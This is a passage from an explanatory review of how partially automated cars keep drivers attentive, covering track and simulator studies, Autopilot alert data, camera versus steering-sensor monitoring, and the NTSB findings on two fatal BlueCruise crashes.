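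There are several reasons to be cautious about the crash figures. Drivers gave their trust ratings after the event, so some who had crashed may have reported high trust to explain why they did nothing. The drivers knew they were in an experiment, with a backup driver and a test leader in the car, and some said that hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. Nobody drove the same route manually, so the experiments cannot show how many manual drivers would have hit an obstacle revealed so late.

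The 2026 simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people supervising a hands-free car with people driving manually. When hazards developed, those supervising made their first maneuver significantly later and had less time left before a collision. There was little sign that they looked at the hazards later, and the researchers suspect that the one significant difference in when they first looked was due to chance. Simulators are artificial, but this study and the track experiments both suggest that automation can delay drivers' response to a hazard without delaying when they look at it.

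A driver supervising an automated car has to notice a hazard and then decide whether the car will deal with it. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving*, Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues (2016) had people do visual tasks of various lengths before showing them a road scene that might contain a hazard. The time they had spent looking away made no difference to how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard, so a driver who looks back in time may spot the danger well enough. But participants responded by pressing a handheld button and did not have to decide whether the car would deal with the hazard itself.

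### Can training or past failures help?

A driver who understands a system's weak points should supervise it better, and there is some evidence for this. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognize failures that they could see coming, rather than mechanical faults or software errors that arrive without warning. When a failure was predictable, they changed where they looked beforehand, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. Because all 16 had the training, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

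The drivers in the Volvo class had learned about the kind of obstacle they later met, but 16 of the 60 still hit it. They had attended the class up to two weeks earlier, and had just spent half an hour in a car that drove faultlessly. The researchers suggest that trust built up during a drive can override what people learned before it.

Drivers might learn more from experiencing a failure than from a class. In the flight simulator, people whose automation varied in quality stayed more alert to its misses. In the second track experiment, which included a test of this idea, the car drifted into the next lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing about it. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. In the third experiment, which had no drift, eight of the 30 drivers who met the bag hit it. One visible failure gave no obvious protection, although the groups were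 small and had received different instructions. Drivers may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, or they may not have connected drifting out of a lane with failing to avoid a bag.

Still, 72% of the drivers avoided the obstacle, which the car would have hit every time if nobody had been supervising. A supervising driver is much better than no backup, though far less reliable than a carmaker would accept in a brake.

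### Four failures, one requirement

An attention requirement has to cover at least four different failures, and a camera that tracks where the driver is looking is suited mainly to the first.

| Failure | What the driver is doing | Can gaze monitoring detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Attending to a phone, a screen or another task | Yes, if the eyes leave the road |
| Mind-wandering | Facing the road while thinking about something else | Rarely |
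| Sleepiness | Struggling to stay awake, or asleep | Closed eyes, yes; earlier drowsiness, only if the system is built to look for it |
| Mistaken expectation | Watching a hazard and waiting for the car to act | No |

Even distraction is only partly visible, since a driver can look straight ahead while absorbed in a phone conversation. Mind-wandering may show in how the eyes move over several minutes. Pipkorn and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of the track drives that found three warning signs of a later crash: looking at the road too little, responding slowly to attention reminders, and keeping the eyes unusually fixed on the center of the road.

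Gaze-based reminders seem to help keep drivers awake. None of the 76 drivers who had them fell asleep, although two reported extreme sleepiness. But only one of the 30 drivers in the baseline fell asleep, so the difference could be due to chance.

A better monitor would have to combine several signals. In *DEV*, Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025) propose cars that adjust their automation to the driver's state. They point out that a driver's involvement can be estimated but not measured directly, and suggest basing the estimate on drowsiness, mental workload, distraction, emotion and intoxication. They do not include what the driver expects the car to do.

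A driver's gaze might still indirectly show that they expect the car to cope. About 70% of the drivers who crashed on the track had paid little visual attention to the road earlier in the drive, perhaps because they already trusted the car. A camera could identify many such drivers well before any hazard appeared. But these drivers crashed even though they had been getting reminders throughout the drive.

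## Do attention alerts make drivers more attentive?

Attention alerts reliably change drivers' behavior, but mostly the behavior that stops the alert. If nudging the steering wheel silences the alert, a driver may do that and go back to a phone. An alert that stops only when the driver looks up at the road at least gets the driver to start supervising the car.

### A month with Autopilot

*Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab, provides the most detailed evidence on how drivers adapt to alerts. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot monitored them through a torque sensor in the steering wheel and did not yet use the car's cabin camera for this.

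The alerts came in stages. First, the central display silently showed a small icon of gray hands on a wheel, a flashing blue light and a message to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two. In the last stage, the tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver was locked out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

In 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. They stopped 98% of the alerts at the silent first stage. The other 72 escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

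The researchers coded the video from ten seconds before each alert to ten seconds after it. Drivers had both hands off the wheel 48% of the time before first-stage alerts and 35% of the time after them. Their other behavior changed little. They looked at the road, windows or mirrors 77% of the time before and 74% after, and spent 26% of the time on non-driving tasks before and 23% after. While an alert was showing, drivers looked at the road only 56% of the time, because many of them were looking at the display.

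Over the month, the drivers also learned how the alerts worked.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

The rate of first-stage alerts rose 26% (95% confidence interval 15% to 38%), while the rate of escalations fell 64% (23% to 83%). Drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel in both the first week and the last, but by the last week they let go about a second sooner after the alert stopped. Mueller and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which regular users of partial automation found reminders only mildly annoying and lockouts much worse. For such a driver, letting the first alert appear and then stopping it would be only mildly annoying. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, said that if drivers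 are trained to think attention means nudging the wheel, they will do exactly that.

In the periods around first-stage alerts, drivers also became less engaged in driving. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the shares spent on non-driving tasks and on looking down or over the shoulder each rose by 9 points. The share spent looking at the central display, which the researchers counted separately, fell by 8 points, so the total time spent looking away from the road probably changed little. The shift may still matter, since the display shows the car's speed and Autopilot's status and a phone does not. The study didn't measure the length of each glance, so it can't show whether off-road glances of more than two seconds became more common.

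The Tesla study also had no comparison group without alerts. Drivers in two of the Volvo groups became more distracted after the first two weeks, and the Tesla drivers might have done the same, or worse, without alerts. The lack of a comparison group without alerts is also one reason the effect of Volvo's reminder update is unclear.

The drop in lockouts is weaker evidence than it looks, because one driver accounted for 12 of the 16. That driver may have learned to avoid them, as the researchers suggest, but one person's behavior could have changed for many other reasons. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them within two seconds. They may have missed or not understood the message.

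### False alarms

In 52% of the first-stage alerts where the video showed the driver's hands, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel, as the rule required. The hand was apparently not turning the wheel enough for the torque sensor to register it.

The 26% rise in first-stage alerts combines two opposite trends. Multiplying each week's alert rate by the share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel gives about 210 false alarms per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 142 in week 4. Alerts to drivers with both hands off the wheel rose from about 52 to 189 per 1,000 miles. These figures are rough because the researchers could not code hand position in every video, but they suggest that by the end of the month drivers let go of the wheel far more often and false alarms were less frequent.

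Some of the apparent rise in distraction around alerts could come from a change in which moments set off an alert, even if drivers were no more distracted over the trip as a whole. The researchers analyzed only the periods around alerts, and by week 4 more of those alerts went to drivers who had actually let go of the wheel.

Whether an alert counts as false depends on what it is meant to detect. If a driver is reading a phone with one hand on the wheel, a hands-on reminder is a false alert for hand position, even though the driver is inattentive. Of the nine lockouts where the video showed the hands, eight began with a hand on the wheel. This is partly due to a serious fault in the sensor, but some drivers may also have been too busy to notice a silent icon. In the ten seconds before alerts that escalated, drivers spent about half their time on non-driving tasks.

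A false alarm briefly takes an attentive driver's eyes off the road and gives them a reason to treat the next alert as a nuisance. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, a survey about a camera-based system, suggests that drivers who get many alerts are probably the ones who would benefit most from them. Its authors think drivers might accept the alerts more readily if they understood which behaviors trigger them.

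### Steering sensors and cameras

A camera can respond when a driver looks away, which matters more than letting go of the wheel. AAA, the federation of American motoring clubs, compared the two approaches on a California toll road in *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022). It tested two cars with driver-facing cameras (a Cadillac Escalade with Super Cruise and a Subaru Forester) and two that checked only the steering wheel (a Hyundai Santa Fe and a Tesla Model 3). Four staff members took turns letting go of the wheel and looking down, with their heads either facing forward or turned toward the center console. After each alert, they looked up for about five seconds before starting again. A colleague in the passenger seat watched the traffic.

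The cars with cameras gave an alert after five to eight seconds on average, and the others took about 50 seconds longer. The Tesla's alerts came every 37 to 39 seconds. The Hyundai's delay ranged from less than 20 seconds to about two minutes. Darkness did not notably affect the cameras.

AAA also reported that test drivers were "engaged" about five times as much of the time in the cars with cameras. That figure comes from the test procedure and doesn't measure how real drivers behave. The researchers credited each alert with exactly five seconds of engagement, so if alerts come after *t* seconds of looking away, the engaged share is

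5 / (5 + *t*)

This gives about 42% for *t* = 7 and 8% for *t* = 57, a ratio of about five. If drivers instead watched the road for a minute after each alert, the shares would be 90% and 51%, and the ratio would be less than two. The tests show that cameras detect this kind of inattention much sooner, but they don't show how long a real driver keeps watching the road after an alert.

The delay before the alert also determines which off-road glances a camera can shorten. Suppose the alert comes *a* seconds into a glance and the driver takes *r* seconds to respond. A glance that would have lasted *L* seconds now ends after *a* + *r* seconds, or after *L* if that is sooner. Using *s* again for the time a driver can spare, the dangerous part of the glance is

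min(*L*, *a* + *r*) − *s*

With *a* = 6, *r* = 2.4 and *s* = 1.5, the alert cuts the dangerous part of a 40-second lapse from 38.5 seconds to 6.9. The dangerous part of a three-second glance stays at 1.5 seconds, because the driver looks back before the alert starts. A camera with this timing can prevent the worst lapses. It has no direct effect on the two-to-five-second glances that are more common with partial automation, though it could affect them indirectly by making drivers more careful in general.

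Some owners deliberately defeat driver monitoring, and although AAA's staff found cameras harder to fool than steering sensors, they managed to fool both.

Studies of people driving with Super Cruise don't easily show what its camera contributes. *Do Drivers Pay Attention during Highway-Based Automated Lane Changes* (2024) studied 12 people in the Washington, D.C. area who each borrowed a car with Super Cruise for ten days. All 12 used the same camera-monitored, hands-free system, so the study can't separate the effect of being monitored from the effect of not having to hold the wheel. *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) covers much more driving, with 27 people traveling 354,768 miles over 14 months with a prototype partial automation system switched on. They responded readily to its attention reminders, but drivers who respond to every reminder can still need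 many of them.

It may be common for drivers to need more attention alerts over time. In the AAA Foundation's six-to-eight-week study of commuters, warnings became more frequent as drivers gained experience, according to *A multi-method approach to understanding drivers' experiences and behavior*.

### Prompts on a test track

Researchers can compare alerts more directly in experiments, by giving different drivers different versions. Blanco, Atwood and colleagues (2015) did this for the US road safety regulator in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts*. Fifty-six people each spent three one-hour sessions in a prototype on a test track, where an experimenter asked them to do tasks such as writing emails. One group got an alert after looking away from the road for two seconds, another after seven seconds, and a third got none. The alerts began with a light,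 then added a vibrating seat after five seconds and a sound after another five.

The seven-second group watched the road more after each prompt than before it. The two-second group did not, but it watched the road most over the whole experiment. An early prompt comes before drivers have become very inattentive, so their attention has less room to improve. A before-and-after comparison would therefore make the seven-second prompt look better, even though its drivers were less attentive overall.

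The before-and-after figures for Autopilot could understate the benefit of its alerts in the same way. But the alerts depended on steering torque, so wanting to avoid them gave drivers little reason to watch the road.

The track drivers responded more slowly as the experiment went on, averaging 2.4 seconds in the first session and 3.0 in the other two. Some ignored the light and reacted only when the seat vibrated. In a separate experiment with 25 people, Blanco and colleagues found that drivers took back control 1.3 seconds after an alert that included seat vibration, compared with 4.8 seconds after a purely visual one. This is an argument against starting with a silent icon, as Autopilot did. Designers' reason for starting with one is that drivers who find alerts too annoying may avoid the system or look for ways around it.

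The experimenters also made the car drift out of its lane while the driver was busy. When the car gave a warning, only one of 54 drivers had to be told to take control. Without a warning, 23 of 49 had to be told. Such warnings evidently help a great deal, but the car can give them only if it detects the failure.

The experiment differed from ordinary driving in two ways that limit its findings. The researchers assigned the distracting tasks, so the results provide little evidence about whether prompts would discourage people from picking up a phone in the first place. The researchers also didn't tell drivers why they were being prompted, so some may have looked up mainly to find out what was wrong.

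Llaneras, Cannon and Green (2017), in *Strategies to Assist Drivers in Remaining Attentive While Under Partially Automated Driving*, tested a prototype, closer to a production car, that imposed consequences on drivers who ignored its alerts. Among 25 drivers, these consequences substantially increased compliance with the car's prompts and alerts. If complying means looking at the road, the drivers became more visually attentive, but not necessarily more ready to act. In the Volvo track experiments, drivers who got gaze reminders watched the road almost all the time, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle.

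### Letting drivers steer

An alert comes after attention has lapsed. Shared steering is meant to prevent the lapse by keeping the driver involved. The system keeps centering the car while the driver makes adjustments within the lane, so a driver passing a truck can move over slightly without switching the automation off. The wheel also lets the driver feel small corrections by the system that may be too slight to see.

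When Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues conducted the survey in *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist allowed shared steering, while Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise stopped centering the car when the driver steered. The argument for stopping is that it avoids confusion about who is steering, but drivers may learn to leave the wheel alone because switching the system back on is a nuisance.

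The researchers surveyed 1,260 owners of cars with these four systems. Each watched videos, filmed from the driver's viewpoint in a car of the same make as their own, and answered questions about what they would do. One video showed a clear highway. In another, the car passed a pickup towing a trailer close to the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer swerved in and out of their lane before the car passed them.

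IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that owners of shared-steering systems were 40% less likely than other owners to say they would drive hands-free when passing the steady trailer, and 48% less likely when passing the swerving one. The two groups gave similar answers about hands-free driving on the clear road. Owners of shared-steering systems were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 36% on the clear road, 26% with the steady trailer and 29% with the swerving one.

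The survey measured stated willingness, not behavior. People watching a video know they are supposed to be paying attention, and they have no phone call or long drive to distract them. The owners had also chosen their own cars, so Tesla and GM buyers may differ from Ford and Nissan buyers in ways unrelated to steering. Hands-free driving is less likely to explain the difference between the groups, since each included one hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel.

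Most owners in all four groups believed their system allowed shared steering, but the Tesla and GM systems did not. So if the design influences drivers, it probably does so more through habit than through an understanding of how the system behaves.

Mueller and colleagues cite research showing that drivers tend to steer sooner when their hands are already on the wheel. However, in the Volvo track experiments, requiring hands on the wheel did not make drivers steer earlier around the obstacle. Shared steering requires drivers to do more than rest a hand on the wheel, and it might keep them in the habit of correcting the car. The survey could not test whether they would do so in time. IIHS still checks for shared steering in its safeguard ratings. Only one of 14 systems scored "acceptable" in those ratings, according to *Tesla rated ‘poor’ in automated driving safety test* (Krisher, 2024).

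Thondaiman, Omidokun and colleagues measured gaze directly in a simulator experiment. Thirty-six drivers used systems that had the same capabilities but combined them differently. For example, some put steering and speed support under a single control, while others kept steering separate. Drivers' gaze was steadier and more focused on the road when steering support was separate. This suggests that how a system combines its capabilities can affect where drivers look even without an alert, at least in a simulator.

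## How did two drivers crash while a camera was checking their gaze?

In early 2024, about a week apart, two drivers using Ford's BlueCruise system hands-free ran into stopped cars at more than 70 mph. Three people died. Each car had a camera tracking the driver's eyes, and in the last five seconds before each crash its software rated the driver attentive. The driver in San Antonio was glancing back and forth between the road and a screen. The driver in Philadelphia was facing the windshield, but had been drinking and was probably looking at a phone.

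The NTSB recovered the gaze data from both cars and published its findings in March 2026. Readers can use its report to compare what each driver was doing with what the software counted as attention.

### San Antonio: glances too short to help

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving home to Houston on Interstate 10 in a Ford Mustang Mach-E. BlueCruise was keeping the car in the center lane at about 75 mph, 5 mph over the limit, while he followed directions on the central screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane. Neither the driver nor his car braked or swerved, and the Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

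A driver watching the road would have had time to react. The highway was straight, dry and lit, and the Honda was clearly visible from 1,300 feet away, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of the Honda's rear lights were probably on. Shortly before the Ford arrived, a woman narrowly avoided the Honda by quickly changing lanes. But drivers don't expect a stopped car on a nearly empty highway at night, and from a distance a stopped car looks much like a moving one.

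The camera system stored the Ford driver's gaze five times a second for the last five seconds. The table shows where he looked, how Ford's distraction timer would have run, and his total time looking away since the recording began.

| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Ford's timer at the end of the glance | Total time looking away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Central screen | 1.4 s | 1.4 s |
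| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0 | 1.4 s |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Central screen | 1.6 s | 3.0 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0 | 3.0 s |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Central screen | 1.0 s | 4.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0 | 4.0 s |

He looked at the road three times, for one second in total. An earlier passage of the NTSB's report gives the total as at most 0.4 seconds, but that is the length of the longest glance. The car covered about 134 meters during the four seconds he was looking at the screen.

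The driver's forward glances were too short to reveal much. Drivers can tell that a car ahead has stopped mainly by how fast it grows in their view, and its apparent size is inversely proportional to its distance. When he looked at the road from 3.6 to 3.2 seconds before impact, the Honda's image grew by only an eighth. It grew by a third during his next look, but that look ended 1.2 seconds before impact.

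People are also more likely to miss hazards they don't expect. The NTSB cites experiments in which people watched very short clips of driving scenes. When half the clips contained a hazard, people needed less than half a second to reach 80% accuracy. But Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found that when only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious.

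The driver may not have realized how little he was seeing. He told police at the scene that he "saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes of a conversation with him two weeks later, he acknowledged that he might have glanced at the screen but said he was "definitely paying attention to the road".

### Two ways to count the same glances

Ford's system had alerted him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. It alerts drivers when they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. The alert is a message on the instrument cluster and a chime, which come together unless the driver is looking at the cluster, in which case the chime follows three seconds after the message.

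Both of the San Antonio alerts included the chime, so the driver had been looking away for either five or eight seconds before each one. The NTSB adds the four seconds in the table and calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. That window is slightly too short. Most of the lapse before the first alert happened more than 30 seconds before impact, so the total covers the last 34 to 37 seconds. It also leaves out the time he took to respond to each alert and any shorter glances away between them.

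Ford's timer resets whenever the camera detects a forward look of at least 0.2 seconds. In the final five seconds before the crash, the timer never passed 1.6 seconds, and the driver could have continued the same pattern without getting another alert. In principle, a driver could repeatedly look away for 4.8 seconds and glance ahead for 0.2, and would be looking away 96% of the time.

A limit on the length of single glances would not have caught his inattention either, because each of his last three glances at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the maximum that US federal guidelines recommend for a glance at an in-car device. The danger came from how little he looked at the road between those glances.

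The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), which rates the safety of new cars, adds up short glances. Its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) counts a driver as distracted after a total of 10 seconds looking away within a 30-second period. The count ends only when the driver looks ahead long enough to take in the situation, which takes two seconds according to the NTSB's report. A driver who kept repeating the San Antonio pattern would reach the 10-second limit after 12.4 seconds.

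But the table covers only 5 seconds, and 4 seconds of looking away would not trigger a warning under either rule. The second alert sounded 8 seconds before the crash, when this driver had already been looking away for at least 5 seconds, and the recording started 3 seconds later. Whether Euro NCAP's rule would have warned him before impact depends on what he did in those 3 seconds. If he looked at the road for 2 seconds, the count would have gone back to zero and there would have been no further warning. If he took only one shorter look, his total time looking away would have passed the 10-second mark before impact.

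Ford also collected data wirelessly from this car whenever the status of its driver monitoring changed, and the last sample, from 6 seconds before impact, offers one clue about those three seconds. In the Philadelphia car, the sample that followed the alert recorded the driver's eyes returning to the road. If the San Antonio sample recorded the same thing, the driver looked ahead for no more than a second before looking back at the screen. His total time looking away would then have reached 7 seconds by the time he looked up, 8.4 by the end of the first glance in the table, and 10 at 1.6 seconds before impact.

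So Euro NCAP's rule would probably have produced a warning where Ford's produced none. This is an inference from an incomplete record, and the warning might not have prevented the crash. The Ford was about 53 meters from the Honda 1.6 seconds before the crash, and it would have needed about 57 meters to stop, even with full braking and no reaction time.

If the driver had been looking away for 8 seconds before the second alert, he would have reached the 10-second limit for another warning about 6 seconds before impact, with 200 meters left. But Ford's own alert, 8 seconds before impact, had given him about 267 meters, and he still crashed. Another warning might have made him look up for longer, or he might have glanced ahead and gone back to the map.

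Euro NCAP also sets a limit of three to four seconds for a single long glance. Under that limit, the alert 8 seconds before impact would have come at least a second earlier. That might have helped, because the Honda was already in view.

Euro NCAP's rules also have gaps. A driver could spend 79% of the time looking away without a warning by taking four looks away of 2.4 seconds each, with 0.2-second glances at the road between them, and then looking ahead for two seconds to clear the count. The protocol also lets carmakers suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first, provided the car can respond in other ways, such as by making its collision-avoidance systems more sensitive. A car that met the standard might therefore have given no further warning in San Antonio, since the driver had already had one.

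### Philadelphia: eyes forward, attention elsewhere

In the last five seconds before the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded no time looking away, so no rule limiting such time would have helped in those seconds. At 3:16 a.m. on March 3, 2024, a 23-year-old woman was using Ford's BlueCruise hands-free in the left lane of Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down ahead of her in the lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 72 mph and pushed it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing beside the Elantra, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of the car.

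Twenty-six seconds before the crash, the system alerted the Ford driver for looking away, and three seconds later it recorded her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds before impact, it classified her gaze as on the windshield and rated her attentive with high confidence. But a still image from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her left hand holding a dark object near the top of the steering wheel, with her thumb wrapped around it.

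NTSB investigators reconstructed the scene in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility. They matched the seat and steering wheel to the crash image, then had a volunteer hold a phone in the same position and look at it. The software classified his gaze as on the windshield whether he held the phone upright or sideways. When he looked at the top of the steering wheel without a phone there, the software correctly classified his gaze as on the instruments.

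The software estimates the direction of the driver's gaze, and a phone held up in front of the windshield is in the same direction as the road behind it. The camera sits on the steering column facing the driver, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. Measuring gaze direction more accurately would not solve this. The system would have to detect the phone, or detect from how the eyes move or focus that the driver is looking at something close.

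Euro NCAP tests whether a camera detects phones in several positions, including some high on the steering wheel and some in front of the windshield. But the test excludes phones held in the central part of the driver's view through the windshield. The phone in Philadelphia may have been in that area, so a car that passed the test might still have missed it.

The evidence that she was using a phone is circumstantial. Her phone records show a five-second call nine minutes before the crash and no call or text at the time of impact. Investigators never obtained the phone, so they couldn't check whether she was using an app. The volunteer was three inches taller than she was, so the reconstruction is approximate. It shows that the system would have let her look at a phone without alerting her, and the image suggests that she was looking at one.

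### Alcohol and speed

Alcohol might explain her failure to respond even if she was looking at the road. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found 0.126 grams of alcohol per deciliter of serum, the liquid part of blood. The NTSB divided this by 1.2 to estimate the level in whole blood, 0.105, then added 0.01 to 0.025 for each hour since the crash, the rate at which a person typically eliminates alcohol. This put her level at the time of the crash at 0.14 to 0.19, roughly twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes a driver is impaired. Another test found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the available records don't give the time of the sample, so the result is little help in judging her condition while driving.

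BlueCruise's camera, which checks only for distraction, could not have flagged any of this.

She was also driving 72 mph in a work zone where the state had lowered the limit from 55 to 45 mph. BlueCruise does not slow down for work zones by itself. Ford offers a separate feature that adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it and can set the feature to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB infers that the feature was off, since she was going faster than that setting allows.

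The Elantra was in clear view from at least 524 feet (160 meters) away, which gives a driver about 5 seconds of warning at 71 mph and 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit. With full braking, a car like this needs about 51 meters to stop from 71 mph and 21 meters from 45 mph. That leaves the driver about 3.4 seconds to notice the Elantra and start braking at the higher speed, and 6.9 seconds at the lower one. Obeying the limit would have doubled the time available for the rest of an off-road glance (*g*) and the decision to act (*d*) in the timing inequality.

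She may have had even less time than that. A car ahead of her in the same lane swerved around the stopped cars shortly before she reached them. The Ford stored data on traffic ahead for only the last two seconds, so the NTSB could not tell how long that car had blocked her view. In the Volvo track experiments, more than a quarter of sober, warned drivers hit an obstacle revealed in the same way.

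The NTSB concludes that the Philadelphia driver had "adequate opportunity" to respond. Its analysis best supports this conclusion for a driver at the posted limit. It says such a driver would likely have had time to at least begin an evasive maneuver. An attentive, sober driver might also have crashed at 72 mph, with another car possibly in the way. The NTSB says alcohol, disengagement and speed may have interacted, but its evidence is not enough to separate their effects.

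### Why neither car braked

Automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars but did not activate in either crash. Ford's system brakes only when combined camera and radar data indicate a hazard with high confidence. In Philadelphia, it registered the Elantra as a stationary object 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of zero; braking requires five. It requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late to help. In San Antonio, the unit that should have stored the same data failed to record the crash.

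Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of these systems to brake for a stationary car at highway speed in the dark. When Ford built the cars, US safety raters tested automatic braking for a stopped car at speeds up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP tested it at up to about 50 mph. Good scores in those tests were therefore weak evidence of how the systems would perform at 72 or 75 mph.

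BlueCruise's cruise control didn't help either. Ford designed it so that, above 65 mph, it does not slow down for an object its sensors have never detected moving, because it might otherwise brake for a sign or an overpass. The owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system, but did not mention this limit. A driver who is used to the car slowing down behind moving traffic could easily expect it to slow down for a stopped car too.

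In both crashes, the car had missed the hazard, so the driver's attention was the only remaining safeguard. Attention requirements are meant for this situation, and at least in San Antonio, the driver had time to respond.

### From steering sensors to cameras

The NTSB had investigated four earlier crashes involving partial automation, all in Teslas that used steering torque to monitor the driver's attention. The first was a fatal collision with a truck near Williston, Florida, in 2016. The driver used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. A torque sensor can miss a light grip, so his hands may have been on the wheel for longer, but the system let him continue with almost no sign that he was supervising it.

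In Mountain View, California, in 2018, the driver was playing a game on his phone when his car hit a crash attenuator, a cushioned barrier at the side of the highway. The other two Teslas hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California, in 2018 and a truck in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019. In all four cases, the NTSB found that the drivers were inattentive because they relied too much on the automation.

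Ford's camera fixed a weakness of those systems by detecting when a driver looked away from the road for five seconds. It alerted both Ford drivers for doing so less than half a minute before they crashed. The NTSB considers Ford's combination of gaze and steering checks an improvement on steering torque alone. Consumer Reports and IIHS had also rated BlueCruise favorably compared with other carmakers' systems, so these failures did not come from an unusually poor product. The NTSB has asked Ford to make its cameras add up short glances and distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road.

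### What these crashes cannot show

NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said at the hearing on the two crashes that hands-free systems are convenient but do not improve safety, because people rely on them too much (Funk, 2026, *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer*). She may be right, but the investigations can't establish it, because they don't show how often similar drivers crash without such a system.

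It is hard to know how much the automation contributed to these two crashes. People also look at maps and phones while driving manually, and in 2023 more than 12,000 people in the United States died in crashes involving a drunk driver. The NTSB attributes both drivers' behavior partly to overreliance. Its reasons include their long looks away, their repeated distraction after an alert and, in San Antonio, the driver's familiarity with the system. This explanation is reasonable, but investigators cannot observe how the same drivers would have behaved on those nights in ordinary cars.

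The investigators also see only the failures. Suppose the car misses *H* hazards that would otherwise cause a crash, and the driver deals with a fraction *q* of them. The number of crashes is

(1 − *q*)*H*

The crash files don't show how often drivers catch the hazards that the automation misses. Drivers could have caught two of four such hazards or 19,998 of 20,000, and either would leave two crashes. The crash count is also unreliable, since Ford learned about the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum and about the Philadelphia crash from the NTSB.

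Even a good estimate of *q* would not isolate the effect of the attention requirement, because some drivers would have watched the road without one. If an alert makes a driver look up in time to brake for a stopped car, there is no crash to investigate, and probably only the driver knows what happened.

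## Do partly automated cars crash less often?

Independent studies have found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. Tesla reports about half as many serious crashes per mile with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) as in manually driven Teslas on the same kinds of road. Some or all of that difference may come from who uses the system and when.

To calculate a crash rate, researchers need to know how many crashes happened and how far the cars drove. For partial automation, they also need to know whether the system was on, and US police reports don't record that.

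### Insurance claims and police reports

One way to avoid this problem is to compare cars that have a system with similar cars that lack it, whether or not drivers switched it on. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), a sister organization of IIHS that studies insurance claims, did this in 2021 for Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and for BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017.

According to a later summary by IIHS (2024), Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles than Rogues without them. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation system, reduced claims further. BMWs with collision warning and automatic braking had 13% fewer such claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control had 25% fewer. BMW's partial automation system, Driving Assistant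 Plus, added no significant benefit.

Even the improvement from 13% to 25% may not be due to adaptive cruise control, because BMW fitted better automatic braking to the cars that had it (Cicchino, 2024, *Convenience or safety system?*). On some models, the basic braking system worked only up to 35 mph, while the better one worked at all speeds.

Insurance claims come from every kind of road, including parking lots, so they could hide a benefit that exists only on highways. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied the same models using police-reported crashes in 17 states between 2013 and 2022. She counted only crashes in which the study car rear-ended another vehicle and crashes in which a car left its lane unintentionally, because these are the types that partial automation might prevent. She estimated mileage from odometer readings and adjusted for state, model year, and the driver's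 age and gender.

On limited-access highways, Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 49% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than Rogues without them. Rogues that also had partial automation had 62% fewer. Their crash rate was 26% lower than that of Rogues with only the warning and braking systems, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This appears to be the benefit that did not show up in the insurance data.

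### Fewer crashes where the system was probably off

Cicchino then repeated the analysis on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely use partial automation. Below 37 mph, ProPILOT Assist centers the car in its lane only when it is following another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, the difference between the two groups of Rogues should have shrunk or disappeared on these roads.

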